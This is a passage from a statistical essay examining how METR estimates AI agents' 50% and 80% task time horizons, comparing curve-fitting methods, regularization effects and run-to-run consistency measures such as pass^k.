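A much larger dispute is over what the 80% horizon measures. In a February 2026 online post, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss claims that METR overstates the capability of current models at 80% success by roughly a factor of ten.

Moss's Bayesian model starts with assumptions about plausible values and updates them with METR's results. It gives each task its own slope and its own difficulty, which depends on how long the task takes a human, plus a random deviation. These deviations are large enough that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long, which corresponds to a spread s of about 1.55.

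With a model like this, an 80% horizon can be defined in two ways. The typical horizon, as Moss calls it, is the length at which the agent has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance on a randomly chosen task of that length. In the earlier example, with b = 2, s = 2 and a one-hour 50% horizon, the typical 80% horizon is 30 minutes and the marginal one is 10 minutes. The two definitions agree at 50%. Moss argues that the marginal horizon is the one that matters in practice, since someone giving an agent a half-hour job doesn't know whether it is one of the hard ones.

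So far, this is the same averaging argument. Moss argues that METR reports something close to the typical horizon but should report the marginal one, and that the difference is huge. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the post gives a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, while METR's figure is about 15 minutes.

Kwa replied in the discussion under the post that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. METR fits its curve to every run on every task, so the data near the one-hour mark include both easy and hard one-hour tasks. METR doesn't calculate an average difficulty for each length, so it can't produce the typical horizon. Barry made the same point about the curve's slope. A model that gives each task its own difficulty must average over those difficulties afterwards, but METR's model never separates them, so its fitted slope already reflects the spread in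 difficulty.

Moss conceded that it was wrong to say METR's approach measures the typical horizon, but did not accept that it measures the marginal one. He also doubted that a fitted curve could account for averaging over tasks without explicitly computing the average. I think Kwa and Barry have the stronger argument. A logistic regression on pooled runs estimates the success rate at each length, which is already an average over tasks of that length. The estimate can be poor if the true average isn't logistic, but making it doesn't require knowing each task's difficulty.

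To gauge the size of the claimed error, Kwa compared three 80% horizons for the last model on Moss's plot, which he took to be Opus 4.5: about 110 minutes for Moss's typical version, 42 minutes from METR and 5 minutes for Moss's marginal version. He expected a better statistical model to raise METR's figure. Removing the noise in human times would steepen the slope and lengthen the marginal horizon, and looking only at tasks of average difficulty would give a longer horizon still.

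Barry had already built a Bayesian model that also averages over random tasks. Using TH1.0 data, it gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models, though the differences were mostly within the uncertainty. Moss had used the same marginal definition but got shorter horizons than METR's. Barry guessed that this was because Moss had used a single spread for all tasks, including those with only estimated human times, which made errors in the estimates look like differences in difficulty. Barry treated tasks with estimated and measured times separately, and defined his horizons using only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions.

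That may explain some of the disagreement, but the averaging formula suggests it doesn't explain all of it. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a 50% horizon of an hour and a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes, the slope b for tasks of equal difficulty is about 1.3. Combining this with Moss's spread of 1.55 gives a marginal 80% horizon of about 12 minutes, which is close to METR's figure and far from 0.8. The rest might come from the separate slope that Moss gave each task, because including tasks with very shallow curves would further lower average success on short tasks. Kwa couldn't identify the cause either. Moss wrote later in the discussion that one recorded human time per task gives little information about timing errors, and that estimates of 80% horizons depend heavily on the assumptions used. The distinction between typical and marginal horizons is sound, but the case that METR's figures are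 ten times too high looks weak.

### Giving each task its own difficulty

One of Nguyen and Fithian's models is a useful check because it does the averaging explicitly. They built it by making two changes to the version of METR's fit in which all agents share one slope.

Their Model 1 replaces the straight line in log time with a spline, a smooth flexible curve, which can flatten or steepen but never reverse direction. All the agents share the same spline, so it describes how difficulty for AI generally changes with human time. Model 2 keeps the spline and adds a deviation for each task, along with another that all tasks in the same family share. How much the deviations vary can itself depend on task length. To get an agent's success curve, Nguyen and Fithian average over the deviations that a new task from a new family might have. These are marginal horizons in Moss's sense. (Model 2 also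 allows repeated runs of a task to agree more often than independent runs would.)

The shared-slope fit, Model 1 and Model 2 give nearly the same success curves for the strongest agents. This is hard to reconcile with a tenfold error at 80%, since Model 2 includes the step that METR supposedly left out. But the shared slope is steeper than the one METR fits to Opus 4.6 alone, so the agreement doesn't confirm Opus 4.6's 10-to-1 ratio.

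The 50% horizon changes substantially only for weaker agents, mostly from the GPT-4 era, with METR horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. Estimates for these agents are the most sensitive to the spline's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian tested both models by fitting them to four fifths of the task families and predicting results on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had predicted every family. They used four measures of accuracy, including one focused on success rates near 50% and another on rates near 80%, and weighted the tasks in three ways. Both models did better than the shared-slope fit on all twelve combinations of measure and weighting. Most of the improvement came from the mid-range agents, and for most individual agents the results were too uncertain to show a clear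 difference.

The flat stretch is another reason a curve can be shallow. An agent that succeeds about two thirds of the time on tasks of every length from 2 to 30 minutes has an 80% horizon below 2 minutes and a 50% horizon above 30 minutes, so its horizon ratio is more than 15. METR's formula has only one slope, so fitting it to this plateau makes the curve too shallow on either side.

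## How failures on easy tasks and fitting choices flatten the curve

Even strong agents occasionally fail a task that takes a person two minutes. Such a failure barely changes an agent's overall success rate, but it can make the fitted curve much shallower, because METR's fit heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong.

### What one failure costs

METR's program finds the h and β that make an agent's results most probable. Multiplying hundreds of probabilities would give an unmanageably small number, so the program adds the logarithms of the predicted probabilities instead. This sum is the log-likelihood. A success contributes ln p, where p is the predicted chance of success, and a failure contributes ln(1 − p). Both are negative, so the best curve is the one whose sum is closest to zero.

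| Predicted chance of success | Cost of a success | Cost of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 3.0 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Suppose a steep curve predicts 99.9% success on some easy tasks and a shallow curve predicts 95%. Each failure adds 3.9 more to the log loss under the steep curve, while each success adds only 0.05 less, so it takes 78 successes to make up for one failure. If the agent fails one of ten runs, its results are 32 times as probable under the shallow curve. The fit can therefore favor the shallow curve even if the steep one perfectly describes every task longer than an hour.

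Logistic curves predict very high success rates on short tasks. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 1, the predicted chance of failing a one-minute task is about 1 in 720. With a β of 0.59, it is about 1 in 50. Real agents fail short tasks more often than a steep curve predicts. In Kwa and colleagues' data, models from GPT-4 onwards succeeded on 97 to 100% of the SWAA tasks, but success rates dropped abruptly between these and the longer HCAST tasks.

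### Why a better record can lower the horizon

In METR's note of March 2026, Barry tested how much these failures matter for Claude Opus 4.6. He changed every result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success and refitted the curve. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though he had only turned failures into successes. The horizon ratio fell from about 10 to about 4, which raises β from 0.59 to roughly 1.

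Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at one-minute tasks and succeeds in 60% of its attempts at eight-hour tasks. With only two task lengths, the fitted curve passes exactly through both success rates.

| Failures in 100 one-minute runs | β | 80% horizon | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 1 h 53 min | 14.5 h |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1 h 25 min | 16.4 h |
| 5 | 0.41 | 44 min | 21.4 h |

The results on eight-hour tasks are the same in every row. The agent still succeeds at more than half of these tasks, which are the longest, so the 50% horizon has to be extrapolated. A shallower curve needs a larger increase in task length to fall from 60% to 50%, which makes the estimated horizon longer. If the agent succeeded at only 40% of the eight-hour tasks, its 50% horizon would lie between the two task lengths, and going from one failure to five would lower it from 4.9 hours to 3.8.

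Opus 4.6 is like the stronger agent in this example, because METR has no tasks longer than thirty hours to constrain the long-task end of its curve. Barry found a substantial drop in the 50% horizon only for this model.

With many task lengths, the curve can't pass through every success rate, but its predicted successes must still add up to the actual total (after weighting). Barry's refitted curve is higher than the original on tasks shorter than about six hours. The results between 15 minutes and six hours hadn't changed, so the higher predictions in that range have to be balanced mostly by lower ones on the longest tasks.

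Nine hours isn't a better estimate than twelve, because the model really did fail those short tasks. Still, a quarter of the twelve-hour figure depended on them. Dropping the SWAA tasks altogether changed horizons by less than 10%, so the important failures are probably on HCAST tasks of a few minutes. (The comparison isn't clean, because dropping tasks removes successes as well as failures.)

Extra successes on long tasks can also flatten the curve, and a flatter curve predicts more failures on short tasks. Kwa points out in METR's note on the limits of the method that an agent's 80% horizon can therefore fall when it does better on tasks near its 20% horizon.

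### The penalty METR removed

Until March 3, 2026, METR's code also pushed every slope towards zero. If L is the weighted log-likelihood, the code chose h and β to maximise

$$C \cdot L - \beta^2$$

with C set to 10. Adding a penalty like this is called regularization, and statisticians use it to stop a model with many parameters from fitting accidents in the data. Here, a slope of 1 cost 1 and a slope of 0.6 cost only 0.36, so the program accepted a slightly worse match to the results in exchange for a shallower curve.

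METR's model has only two parameters per agent, so it needed this protection less. The penalty also pulled each agent's slope, β, towards zero, which is a strange default because an agent with β = 0 does equally well on tasks of every length. Barry calls this shrinkage "not well motivated".

The penalty affected strong and weak models differently, as the failures did in the two-length example. It generally lowered 80% horizons, and it tended to raise the 50% horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones, with little effect on models in between. Removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. The penalty is still in the code because leaving it there was simpler, but C is now 100,000, which makes its effect negligible.

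Kwa and colleagues tested different strengths of regularization in 2025, but only for their effect on the growth trend. They varied the strength between 0.01 and 0.2, with and without the weighting for task families, and the date when the trend would reach a one-month horizon hardly changed. Their 50% horizons ran from 2 seconds to 110 minutes, a factor of more than 3,000, and a 20% error in one of them is barely visible on that scale. A test of the trend could therefore easily miss an error in the slopes.

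### Thin ranges of task length

*How to game the METR plot* argues that solving one or two more tasks in the one-to-four-hour range would noticeably raise a model's horizon, because the original suite has only 14 of them. Descriptions of the HCAST tasks are public, so a developer could train on similar tasks, deliberately or not. Most tasks in that range are cybersecurity contests and machine learning problems that developers want their models to solve anyway.

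The essay also suggests that the logistic curve itself may produce the steady growth in horizons. Its author set β to 0.7 for every model and estimated each horizon using only the model's overall accuracy and the list of task lengths. The horizons still grew exponentially. With this method, a model that failed the short tasks and solved the long ones would have the same horizon as one that did the reverse, as long as their overall accuracy was the same.

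A METR employee, replying in a personal capacity, replaced the logistic curve with a straight line in log time. Some of the fits were very bad and the error bars became huge, but the growth was still exponential. The employee said this was because task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, while models' raw scores rise at a roughly steady rate.

Another commenter pointed out that when task lengths are evenly spread, a model's accuracy is enough to find its 50% horizon without fitting a curve. A model with 70% accuracy has a horizon near the 70th percentile of task length. Since the suite runs from one second to thirty hours, each extra percentage point of accuracy lengthens the horizon by about 12%, and five points lengthen it by about 78%. METR's results are close to this. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 75% and GPT-5 about 70%, and Opus 4.5's horizon on the original suite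 was about twice as long as GPT-5's.

The essay's author came to think that the choice of a logistic curve probably doesn't matter. That seems right for the growth of 50% horizons, but the slope depends on which tasks an agent fails, and overall accuracy doesn't show this. Fixing β at 0.7 gives every model a horizon ratio of 7.2, whatever its results.

The essay's complaint about having too little data therefore applies more strongly to slopes and 80% horizons than to the trend the essay criticised. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures on all six two-to-four-hour tasks made its curve steeper. A few solved RE-Bench tasks probably flattened Opus 4.6's curve, since β rises from 0.59 to 0.65 when the fit excludes the public tasks, which include all of RE-Bench.

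### Other curves for the same results

Barry tried eleven alternatives to METR's fit, most of them meant to reduce the influence of failures on easy tasks.

The mildest change is a reliability ceiling, which multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995. The predicted chance of failure is then always at least 0.5%, so a single failure can add at most 5.3 to the log loss. Barry says he didn't consider the number carefully, but he had in mind research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. Estimating the ceiling from the data may not work well either. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* fitted a curve to average success across models, with no fixed upper or lower limit. Without the SWAA tasks, the fitted upper limit was 70%, which the commenter thought looked terrible.

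Barry also combined the ceiling with a model in which repeated runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome. Eight failures on one broken or unusually hard task then count for less than eight failures on different tasks.

The Cauchy curve makes a larger change to the shape:

$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t)\big)$$

Between 20% and 80% success, the Cauchy curve is almost the same as a logistic curve with the same h and β. On easy tasks, it predicts a much higher chance of failure. Where the logistic curve predicts 99.9% success, the Cauchy curve predicts about 95%, so a failure adds 3.1 to the log loss instead of 6.9.

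Least squares keeps the logistic shape but measures error differently, minimising the squared difference between predicted and observed success. A failure adds 0.998 to the total error if the predicted chance of success was 99.9%, and 0.90 if it was 95%, so an overconfident prediction is penalised only slightly more than a fairly confident one. Barry also tried least squares with the Cauchy shape.

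The Weibull curve comes from statistics on how long things survive before failing. For very short tasks, its predicted failure rate shrinks in nearly the same way as the logistic curve's, so using it does little to account for failures on easy tasks. The two curves differ more on long tasks, where the Weibull curve's predicted success rate falls faster.

The four remaining methods don't assume a formula for the whole curve:

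- a local linear fit, which uses the nearest half of the data at each point;
- a smooth spline that can only fall as tasks get longer;
- isotonic regression, which fits the best falling sequence of success rates;
- a rolling average over tasks within a factor of two in length.

With these methods, a failed two-minute task has little or no direct effect on the estimate at ten hours, but each estimate relies on fewer tasks.

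Across all these methods, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varies by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Most of the alternatives lower the 50% horizon and many raise the 80% horizon, which means a steeper curve. Other models' horizons generally change less. The table gives both horizons for four of the fits, calculated from the percentage changes Barry reports and his results after correcting for noise in human times.

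| Curve fitted to Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Horizon ratio | Ratio after noise correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 12.0 h | 70 min | 10.3 | 6.0 |
| Logistic with 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 h | 77 min | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| Weibull | 11.2 h | 68 min | 9.9 | 5.5 |
| Logistic, slope shared by all models | 8.3 h | 96 min | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The ceiling changes the results much less than Barry's test with the short tasks did. It allows for only one failure in 200, so on a steep curve a model is still very unlikely to fail one in 20 five-minute tasks. After the noise correction, all four ratios lie between 5 and 6, so a true ratio of 10 looks doubtful.

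METR's page of current estimates still uses a separate logistic fit for each agent. Kwa has said a decreasing spline would be better, and recommends one to anyone who has enough tasks and wants horizons at higher success rates. METR hadn't switched because the 80% horizon began as an afterthought, the suite had too few tasks to support more parameters, and the logistic method is easy to understand. The logistic method is also fast, which matters because reproducing the full analysis takes about 300,000 fits.

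### One slope for every model

Barry compared the methods by how well they predicted results left out of the fit. He removed a model's runs on one family of tasks, refitted the curve, and predicted the model's success on the missing tasks. He repeated this for every model and family, and scored the predictions by squared error and log-likelihood. He left out whole families because related tasks tend to have similar results.

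The logistic curve with one slope for all models did best on both scores. Barry arrived at it by pulling each model's slope towards the average. The predictions kept improving as he pulled harder, and the limit of that process is a single shared slope. If the data showed real and sizeable differences between models' slopes, some intermediate pull should have predicted best.

METR's own fit, the version with the ceiling, the Weibull curve and the local linear fit all did nearly as well, so a shared slope has no large advantage. The test may also have slightly favoured the shared slope, because Barry removed only one model's runs at a time and other models' runs on the same tasks could still influence it. However, a single number can't contain much information about any one family.

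*Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (2026), an unreviewed personal project by Gabor Gulyas, instead favours isotonic regression, the most flexible kind of curve. In five-fold cross-validation on 18 models, isotonic regression had an 8% lower squared error than the logistic curve and a 2% better log-likelihood score. But if related tasks ended up in different folds, isotonic regression had an advantage that Barry's test would have removed.

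The two projects disagree about which curve is best, but both give reason to doubt the slopes of individual models. Claude Opus 4.5's ratio was 10.7 in METR's December 2025 figures but is only 2.5 in Gulyas's isotonic fits. In those fits, OpenAI's o1-preview has a ratio of 15.5, although Kwa and colleagues' logistic fits had put models of its generation between 4 and 6.

Opus 4.6's β has ranged from 0.59 to about 1 under different versions of the data. A ranking of models by β would therefore depend heavily on the analyst's choices, and small differences in β mean very little. For the 20 models Barry tested, estimating a separate slope for each model instead of a shared one added more noise than information, though the models' true slopes may still differ.

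When the models share a slope, both horizons rank them in the same order, so the 80% horizon adds no information about which is more dependable.

Some arguments depend on individual slopes even more than the 80% horizon does. An online post titled *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* estimates the task length at which a model's success curve crosses that of METR's human testers. Both curves are straight lines in log-odds, and when they are nearly parallel, a very small change in either slope moves the crossing point a long way. In the post's sensitivity check, the crossing point for Opus 4.5 is 35.9 minutes if well-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks.

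Comparing two agents' success rates on short tasks is enough to show whether one fails more often than the other on those tasks, and these rates don't change when an agent solves another eight-hour problem.

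## Whether a shallow slope means an erratic agent

Kwa and colleagues took the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons as a sign that models that sometimes succeed on hard tasks "cannot reliably perform tasks of moderate length". In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus similarly argues that we can learn nothing about reliable performance from a graph of 50% success, and that results look less impressive at 80%. A reader could easily conclude from these arguments that a shallow slope means an erratic agent.

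"Erratic" could mean two different things. An agent might solve some one-hour tasks and fail others, but get the same result every time it repeats a given task. Or it might fail a task on one run and solve it on the next. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent's accuracy doesn't show which of these is happening. The slope of its success curve doesn't show this either.

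### Two agents with the same curve

Suppose two agents both have a 50% horizon of one hour and a horizon ratio of 5, so both succeed on 80% of runs at 12-minute tasks. One is perfectly repeatable, so it always solves 80% of the 12-minute tasks and never solves the other 20%. The other has an 80% chance of success on every run of every 12-minute task. At every other length, too, the share of tasks the repeatable agent solves equals the other agent's chance of success on each run.

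| | Repeatable agent, 12-minute tasks | Coin-flipper, 12-minute tasks | Repeatable agent, 1-hour tasks | Coin-flipper, 1-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run succeeds | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Four runs all succeed | 80% | 41% | 50% | 6% |
| At least one of four succeeds | 80% | 99.8% | 50% | 94% |
| Eight runs all give the same result | 100% | 17% | 100% | 1% |

METR's fit uses only the first row. Take two one-hour tasks with equal weight. If the agent always solves one and never solves the other, they contribute ln p + ln(1 − p) to the log-likelihood, where p is the predicted chance of success. If the agent solves each of them half the time, each contributes half of ln p plus half of ln(1 − p), and the total is the same. So successes can move freely between equally weighted tasks of the same length without changing h or β at all. (The confidence interval would change. METR's resampling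 draws tasks at random, and the repeatable agent's results depend more on which tasks come up.)

The repeatable agent can also have as shallow a slope as we like. With a difficulty spread of s, it solves a task whenever the task's difficulty falls below a fixed limit, so its success curve is simply the cumulative normal curve. That curve reaches 80% at 0.84 standard deviations from the middle, which gives

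$$\frac{t_{50}}{t_{80}} = e^{0.84s}$$

The ratio is 2.3 when the spread s is 1, 5.4 when it is 2 and 12.5 when it is 3. (The averaging formula used earlier gives slightly smaller ratios because it's an approximation.) With Moss's estimate of the spread, about 1.55, a perfectly repeatable agent would have a ratio of 3.7, close to the bottom of the range that Kwa and colleagues reported. For such an agent to match Claude Opus 4.6's ratio of 10.3, the spread would have to be about 2.8, so that a task one standard deviation harder than average is as hard as an average task 16 times as long. That is a large spread, but errors in the human times also contribute to it.

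An agent that never changes its mind about a task could therefore have produced any of the slopes METR has published.

### What repeated runs add

METR already has the data needed to separate the two agents, because it runs each agent several times on each task. The usual statistic for such data is pass^k, the probability that k runs of the same task all succeed. τ-bench, a 2024 test of agents that deal with simulated customers, introduced it as a counterpart to the older pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds.

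If an agent succeeds on c of its n runs at a task, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the estimate

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The estimate of pass^k is the fraction of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With six successes in eight runs, 15 of the 70 groups of four contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^4 is 21%. Raising the observed 75% to the fourth power would give 32%. That method overestimates pass^4 on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the fourth power by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it. Counting groups assumes that the order of the runs doesn't matter, which is false if one attempt leaves behind files or database entries that affect the next.

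For a single task with independent runs, pass^k is just the chance of one success raised to the power k, as *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes. Averaging over tasks breaks this rule, which is what makes the statistic useful here. Let S be the average chance of success on tasks of one length, and let p be the chance on a particular task. Then

$$S(1-S) = \underbrace{(S - \text{pass}^2)}_{\text{runs of one task disagree}} + \underbrace{(\text{pass}^2 - S^2)}_{\text{tasks differ}}$$

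The left side is the total variance of the outcomes. The first term on the right is the average of p(1 − p), which is zero only if the agent always or never solves each task. The second term is the variance of p between tasks, which is zero only if all tasks of that length are equally hard. When S is 80%, the repeatable agent has a pass^2 of 80% and the coin-flipper has a pass^2 of 64%. If an agent had a pass^2 of 72%, half of its variance would come from each term.

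### How often METR's runs agree

Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of agent-task pairs, the agent's runs either all succeeded or all failed. The figure would be about 60% if each run were an independent draw with the success probability given by the fitted curve, which depends only on the agent and how long the task takes a human.

The predicted share of unanimous sets is as high as 60% because many of the tasks lie far from any given agent's horizon. An agent with a 99% chance of success gets six out of six 94% of the time. At 80% that falls to 26%, and at 50% only 3% of sets would be all successes or all failures. The sets with mixed results are therefore the informative ones. They made up 17% of the total, where the curve predicts about 40%, so agents had mixed results less than half as often as they would if their chance of success depended only on how long a task takes humans.

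Differences in difficulty presumably explain most of the missing disagreement, though some of that difficulty isn't shared by every agent. When Nguyen and Fithian gave each task its own difficulty, they still allowed for extra agreement between runs, because one number for the agent and one for the task don't fully describe how that agent does on that task. A task may be unusually hard for just one agent, for example because it requires a tool that agent uses badly.

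Runs could also agree for reasons unrelated to the task. If METR starts six runs together and a server problem hits them all, the six failures provide little more evidence than one. Zhao checked for this by comparing pairs of runs started at about the same time with pairs started at different times. Pooled over all models, the excess correlation within a batch was −0.04 on TH1.1 and 0.01 on TH1.0, with upper interval bounds of roughly 0.1. These results are mildly reassuring, but the test has little power. In Zhao's simulations it detected a true excess of 0.1 no more than 13% of the time, and it can't detect a fault common to every batch.

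Unanimous results don't prove perfect consistency either. An agent with a 90% chance of solving a task will succeed in all six of six runs more than half the time. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) treats this as a general problem, in which differences between tasks and a limited number of runs together affect how reliable an agent appears on a benchmark.

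### Four successes in four runs

Alfredo Agustín Merlet Echavarría's preprint *The reliability gap*, from October 2026, applies pass^k to METR's data in units of time. It fits a curve to pass^4 and finds the human task time at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four of four runs. Zhao reports that this four-run horizon is shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon by a geometric mean factor, over models, of 2.33 on TH1.0 and 2.39 on TH1.1.

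For the imaginary repeatable agent, succeeding four times in a row is no harder than succeeding once, so the two horizons are equal and their ratio is 1. The coin-flipper needs a success rate of 84% per run, or odds of 5.3 to 1, to have an even chance of four successes in a row. With a β of 0.86, the slope that corresponds to a horizon ratio of 5, it reaches those odds only on tasks about 7 times (5.3^(1/0.86)) shorter than its 50% horizon.

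Real agents are well below the coin-flipper's 7 but clearly above 1. An agent with a one-hour horizon would have a four-run horizon of about 25 minutes. On tasks of that length, the fitted curve gives it a 68% chance of succeeding on one run, and by definition it has a 50% chance of succeeding on four in a row. So if it succeeds once, the next three runs all succeed about 74% of the time. That figure would be 31% for the coin-flipper and 100% for the repeatable agent.

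Combining the four-run horizon with the slope also separates the two quantities that the slope alone mixes up, b (how fast success falls with difficulty) and s (the difficulty spread). If difficulty is normally distributed and runs are independent once the task is fixed, a horizon ratio of 5 and a four-run ratio of 2.35 require a b of about 2.1 and an s of about 1.7. These are rough values for a typical model, since the four-run figure is an average over many agents.

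With these values, we can ask what would happen to the horizon ratio if one of the two sources disappeared:

| | Horizon ratio |
|---|---|
| As measured | 5 |
| Same difficulty spread, but every task always or never solved | 4.2 |
| Same b, but all tasks of a length equally hard | 1.9 |

If the agent got the same result every time it attempted a given task, its success curve would be barely steeper. Almost all of the shallowness comes from differences between tasks, including errors in their recorded times.

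Users would still notice this typical agent's inconsistency. At its 50% horizon, two runs of the same task would disagree about 20% of the time, compared with 50% for the coin-flipper and never for the repeatable agent. Disagreement between runs would account for about 40% of the variance in outcomes at that task length. Users could not infer this inconsistency from the slope, because the repeatable agent can have the same slope.

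The result depends on runs being independent. If some of the agreement between METR's runs came from shared faults rather than the tasks, the true inconsistency would be larger and the spread in difficulty would be smaller.

### Whether shallower agents are less consistent

A link between slope and consistency could still exist as a matter of fact. Perhaps the agents with the shallowest curves also happen to be the ones whose runs disagree most. Zhao's estimates for individual models allow a rough check, since they include both β and the distance between the ordinary success curve and the curve for two successes in two runs. (Zhao's purpose is to study how failure builds up during a task.)

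The table converts these estimates for five of the strongest models on TH1.1. The third column is the 50% horizon for one run divided by the 50% horizon for two successes in two runs. The last column is what that ratio would be if the agent were a coin-flipper with the same slope.

| Model | Horizon ratio | One-run horizon ÷ two-run horizon (95% interval) | Same, for a coin-flipper |
|---|---|---|---|
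| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.0 | 1.40 (1.20–1.74) | 2.4 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 4.9 | 1.67 (1.43–2.10) | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.6 | 1.28 (1.16–1.47) | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.0 | 1.36 (1.15–1.98) | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.8 | 1.45 (1.22–1.90) | 4.3 |

Claude Opus 4.6 has by far the shallowest curve of the five, yet requiring a second success lowers its performance by about as much as it lowers that of Gemini 3 Pro, which has the steepest. Claude 4 Opus's performance drops the most, though its slope is unremarkable. Across all ten of the strongest TH1.1 models in Zhao's analysis, the correlation between the logarithms of the two ratios is about −0.2. With only ten models and such wide intervals, a modest link is still possible, especially as the slopes depend on the fitting method. But these results don't support the idea that Opus 4.6's wide gap between its 50% and 80% horizons reflects unusually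 erratic behaviour.

### Scoring consistency directly

Anyone who wants to know how consistent an agent is can measure it without a success curve, and several groups did so in 2026. Rabanser and colleagues treat consistency as one of four parts of reliability, alongside robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety. To score consistency of outcomes, they compute

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}(2\hat{p}_i - 1)^2$$

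where T is the number of tasks and p̂ is the agent's success rate over its runs at one task. A task that the agent always solves scores 1, and so does a task that it never solves. A true success rate of 50% would ideally score 0, although with five runs per task chance raises the average to 0.2. Because (2p̂ − 1)² equals 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂), the score measures the same disagreement between runs as the first term of the variance formula above. An agent's accuracy doesn't determine it. A useless agent that fails everything is perfectly consistent.

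AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, the team's account of its work, describes five runs per task on two benchmarks: GAIA, which tests general assistants, and τ-bench. On GAIA, accuracy and consistency are only loosely related. Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* lists two agents that both score 0.70 for consistency of outcomes, though one has 34.7% accuracy and the other 71.5%. Agents with those accuracies would score about 0.27 and 0.35 over five runs if their chance of success were the same on every task. Among the six agents at the top of the list, consistency ranges from 0.64 to 0.72 and accuracy from 20% to 75%. These scores imply that between two fifths and two thirds of the variance in each agent's outcomes comes from differences between runs of the same task. The team's summary, Princeton's *Key Findings*, also reports a large gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model.

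Rabanser and colleagues also score whether an agent takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of time and money on each run. An agent could solve a task on every run but take a different route each time, which might worry an auditor even though the success curve and pass^k would both look perfect.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) provides a closer real counterpart to the two imaginary agents. It tested agents on 507 business tasks, with 20 runs of each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of runs and GPT-5.4 on 65.4%, a difference well within the margin of error.

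| | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a single run | 66.5% | 65.4% |
| Tasks solved in all 20 runs | 241 | 128 |
| Tasks solved in some runs | 160 | 334 |
| Tasks never solved | 106 | 45 |
| At least one success in 20 runs | 79.1% | 91.1% |

GPT-5.4 gave mixed results on about two thirds of the tasks, and Claude Opus 5 on less than a third. The paper reports a pass^20 of 47.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 30.6% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's figure is hard to reconcile with 128 tasks out of 507, which is 25%, but the gap between the agents is wide with either number. The tasks have no human times, so neither agent has a success curve. If the tasks had human times and the two agents had similar success rates at each length, METR's method would give them nearly identical horizons and slopes.

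GPT-6 Astra came fifth on single runs in the same test, with 58.3%, but second on pass^20, with 46.9%. Most of its successes came from tasks it solved every time.

The evidence of inconsistency is the drop from an agent's single-run success rate to its pass^k, rather than a low pass^k in itself. In ShellBench, a test of everyday tasks published in November 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score but succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half the tasks, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks*. A perfectly consistent agent that always solved half the tasks and always failed the rest would produce much the same figure.

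*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by sorting tasks into those an agent solves on every run, on some runs and on none. It then checks which tasks move between groups when the setup changes. A setup that made the agent more dependable would move tasks from the second group to the first, whereas a change in average success could come from tasks in any group.

### One random task, run once

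The slope is still useful for deciding whether to give an agent a task. Moss's argument for the marginal horizon implies that someone who knows only a task's length and lets the agent try it once faces the averaged curve, whether a failure comes from a task the agent can never do or from bad luck on a task it usually can. Read this way, Kwa and colleagues' remark about tasks of moderate length is correct, and Marcus is right to ask for results above 50%. When the curve is shallow, choosing shorter tasks raises the success rate only slowly.

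The cause starts to matter when the user can run the task again. On a 12-minute task, the coin-flipper succeeds at least once in four attempts 99.8% of the time, so retrying solves the problem if the user can easily recognise a correct result. The repeatable agent stays at 80% however often it tries. But the repeatable agent is better for a job that has to work on 20 successive days, because it still has an 80% chance of getting through all 20, while the coin-flipper has about 1%. The business tasks show the same trade-off. GPT-5.4 solves more of them at least once in 20 attempts, while Claude Opus 5 solves more of them on every attempt.

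Users can also judge a task by more than its length. If an agent is repeatable, one trial run shows whether it can do a particular job, and the shallow curve no longer matters for that job. Users may also notice that the agent handles data conversion well and spreadsheets badly, and assign work accordingly. With the coin-flipper, experience with 12-minute tasks would not help users choose which ones to give it.

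## What the slope can say about failure in the course of a task

An agent may fail a four-hour task because the work is harder than in a one-hour task, or because the work is just as easy but the agent has four times as long to make a mistake. If the second reason is the main one, the success curve is a survival curve, like the ones statisticians draw for patients or light bulbs. It shows the chance that an agent is still on track after a given amount of work.

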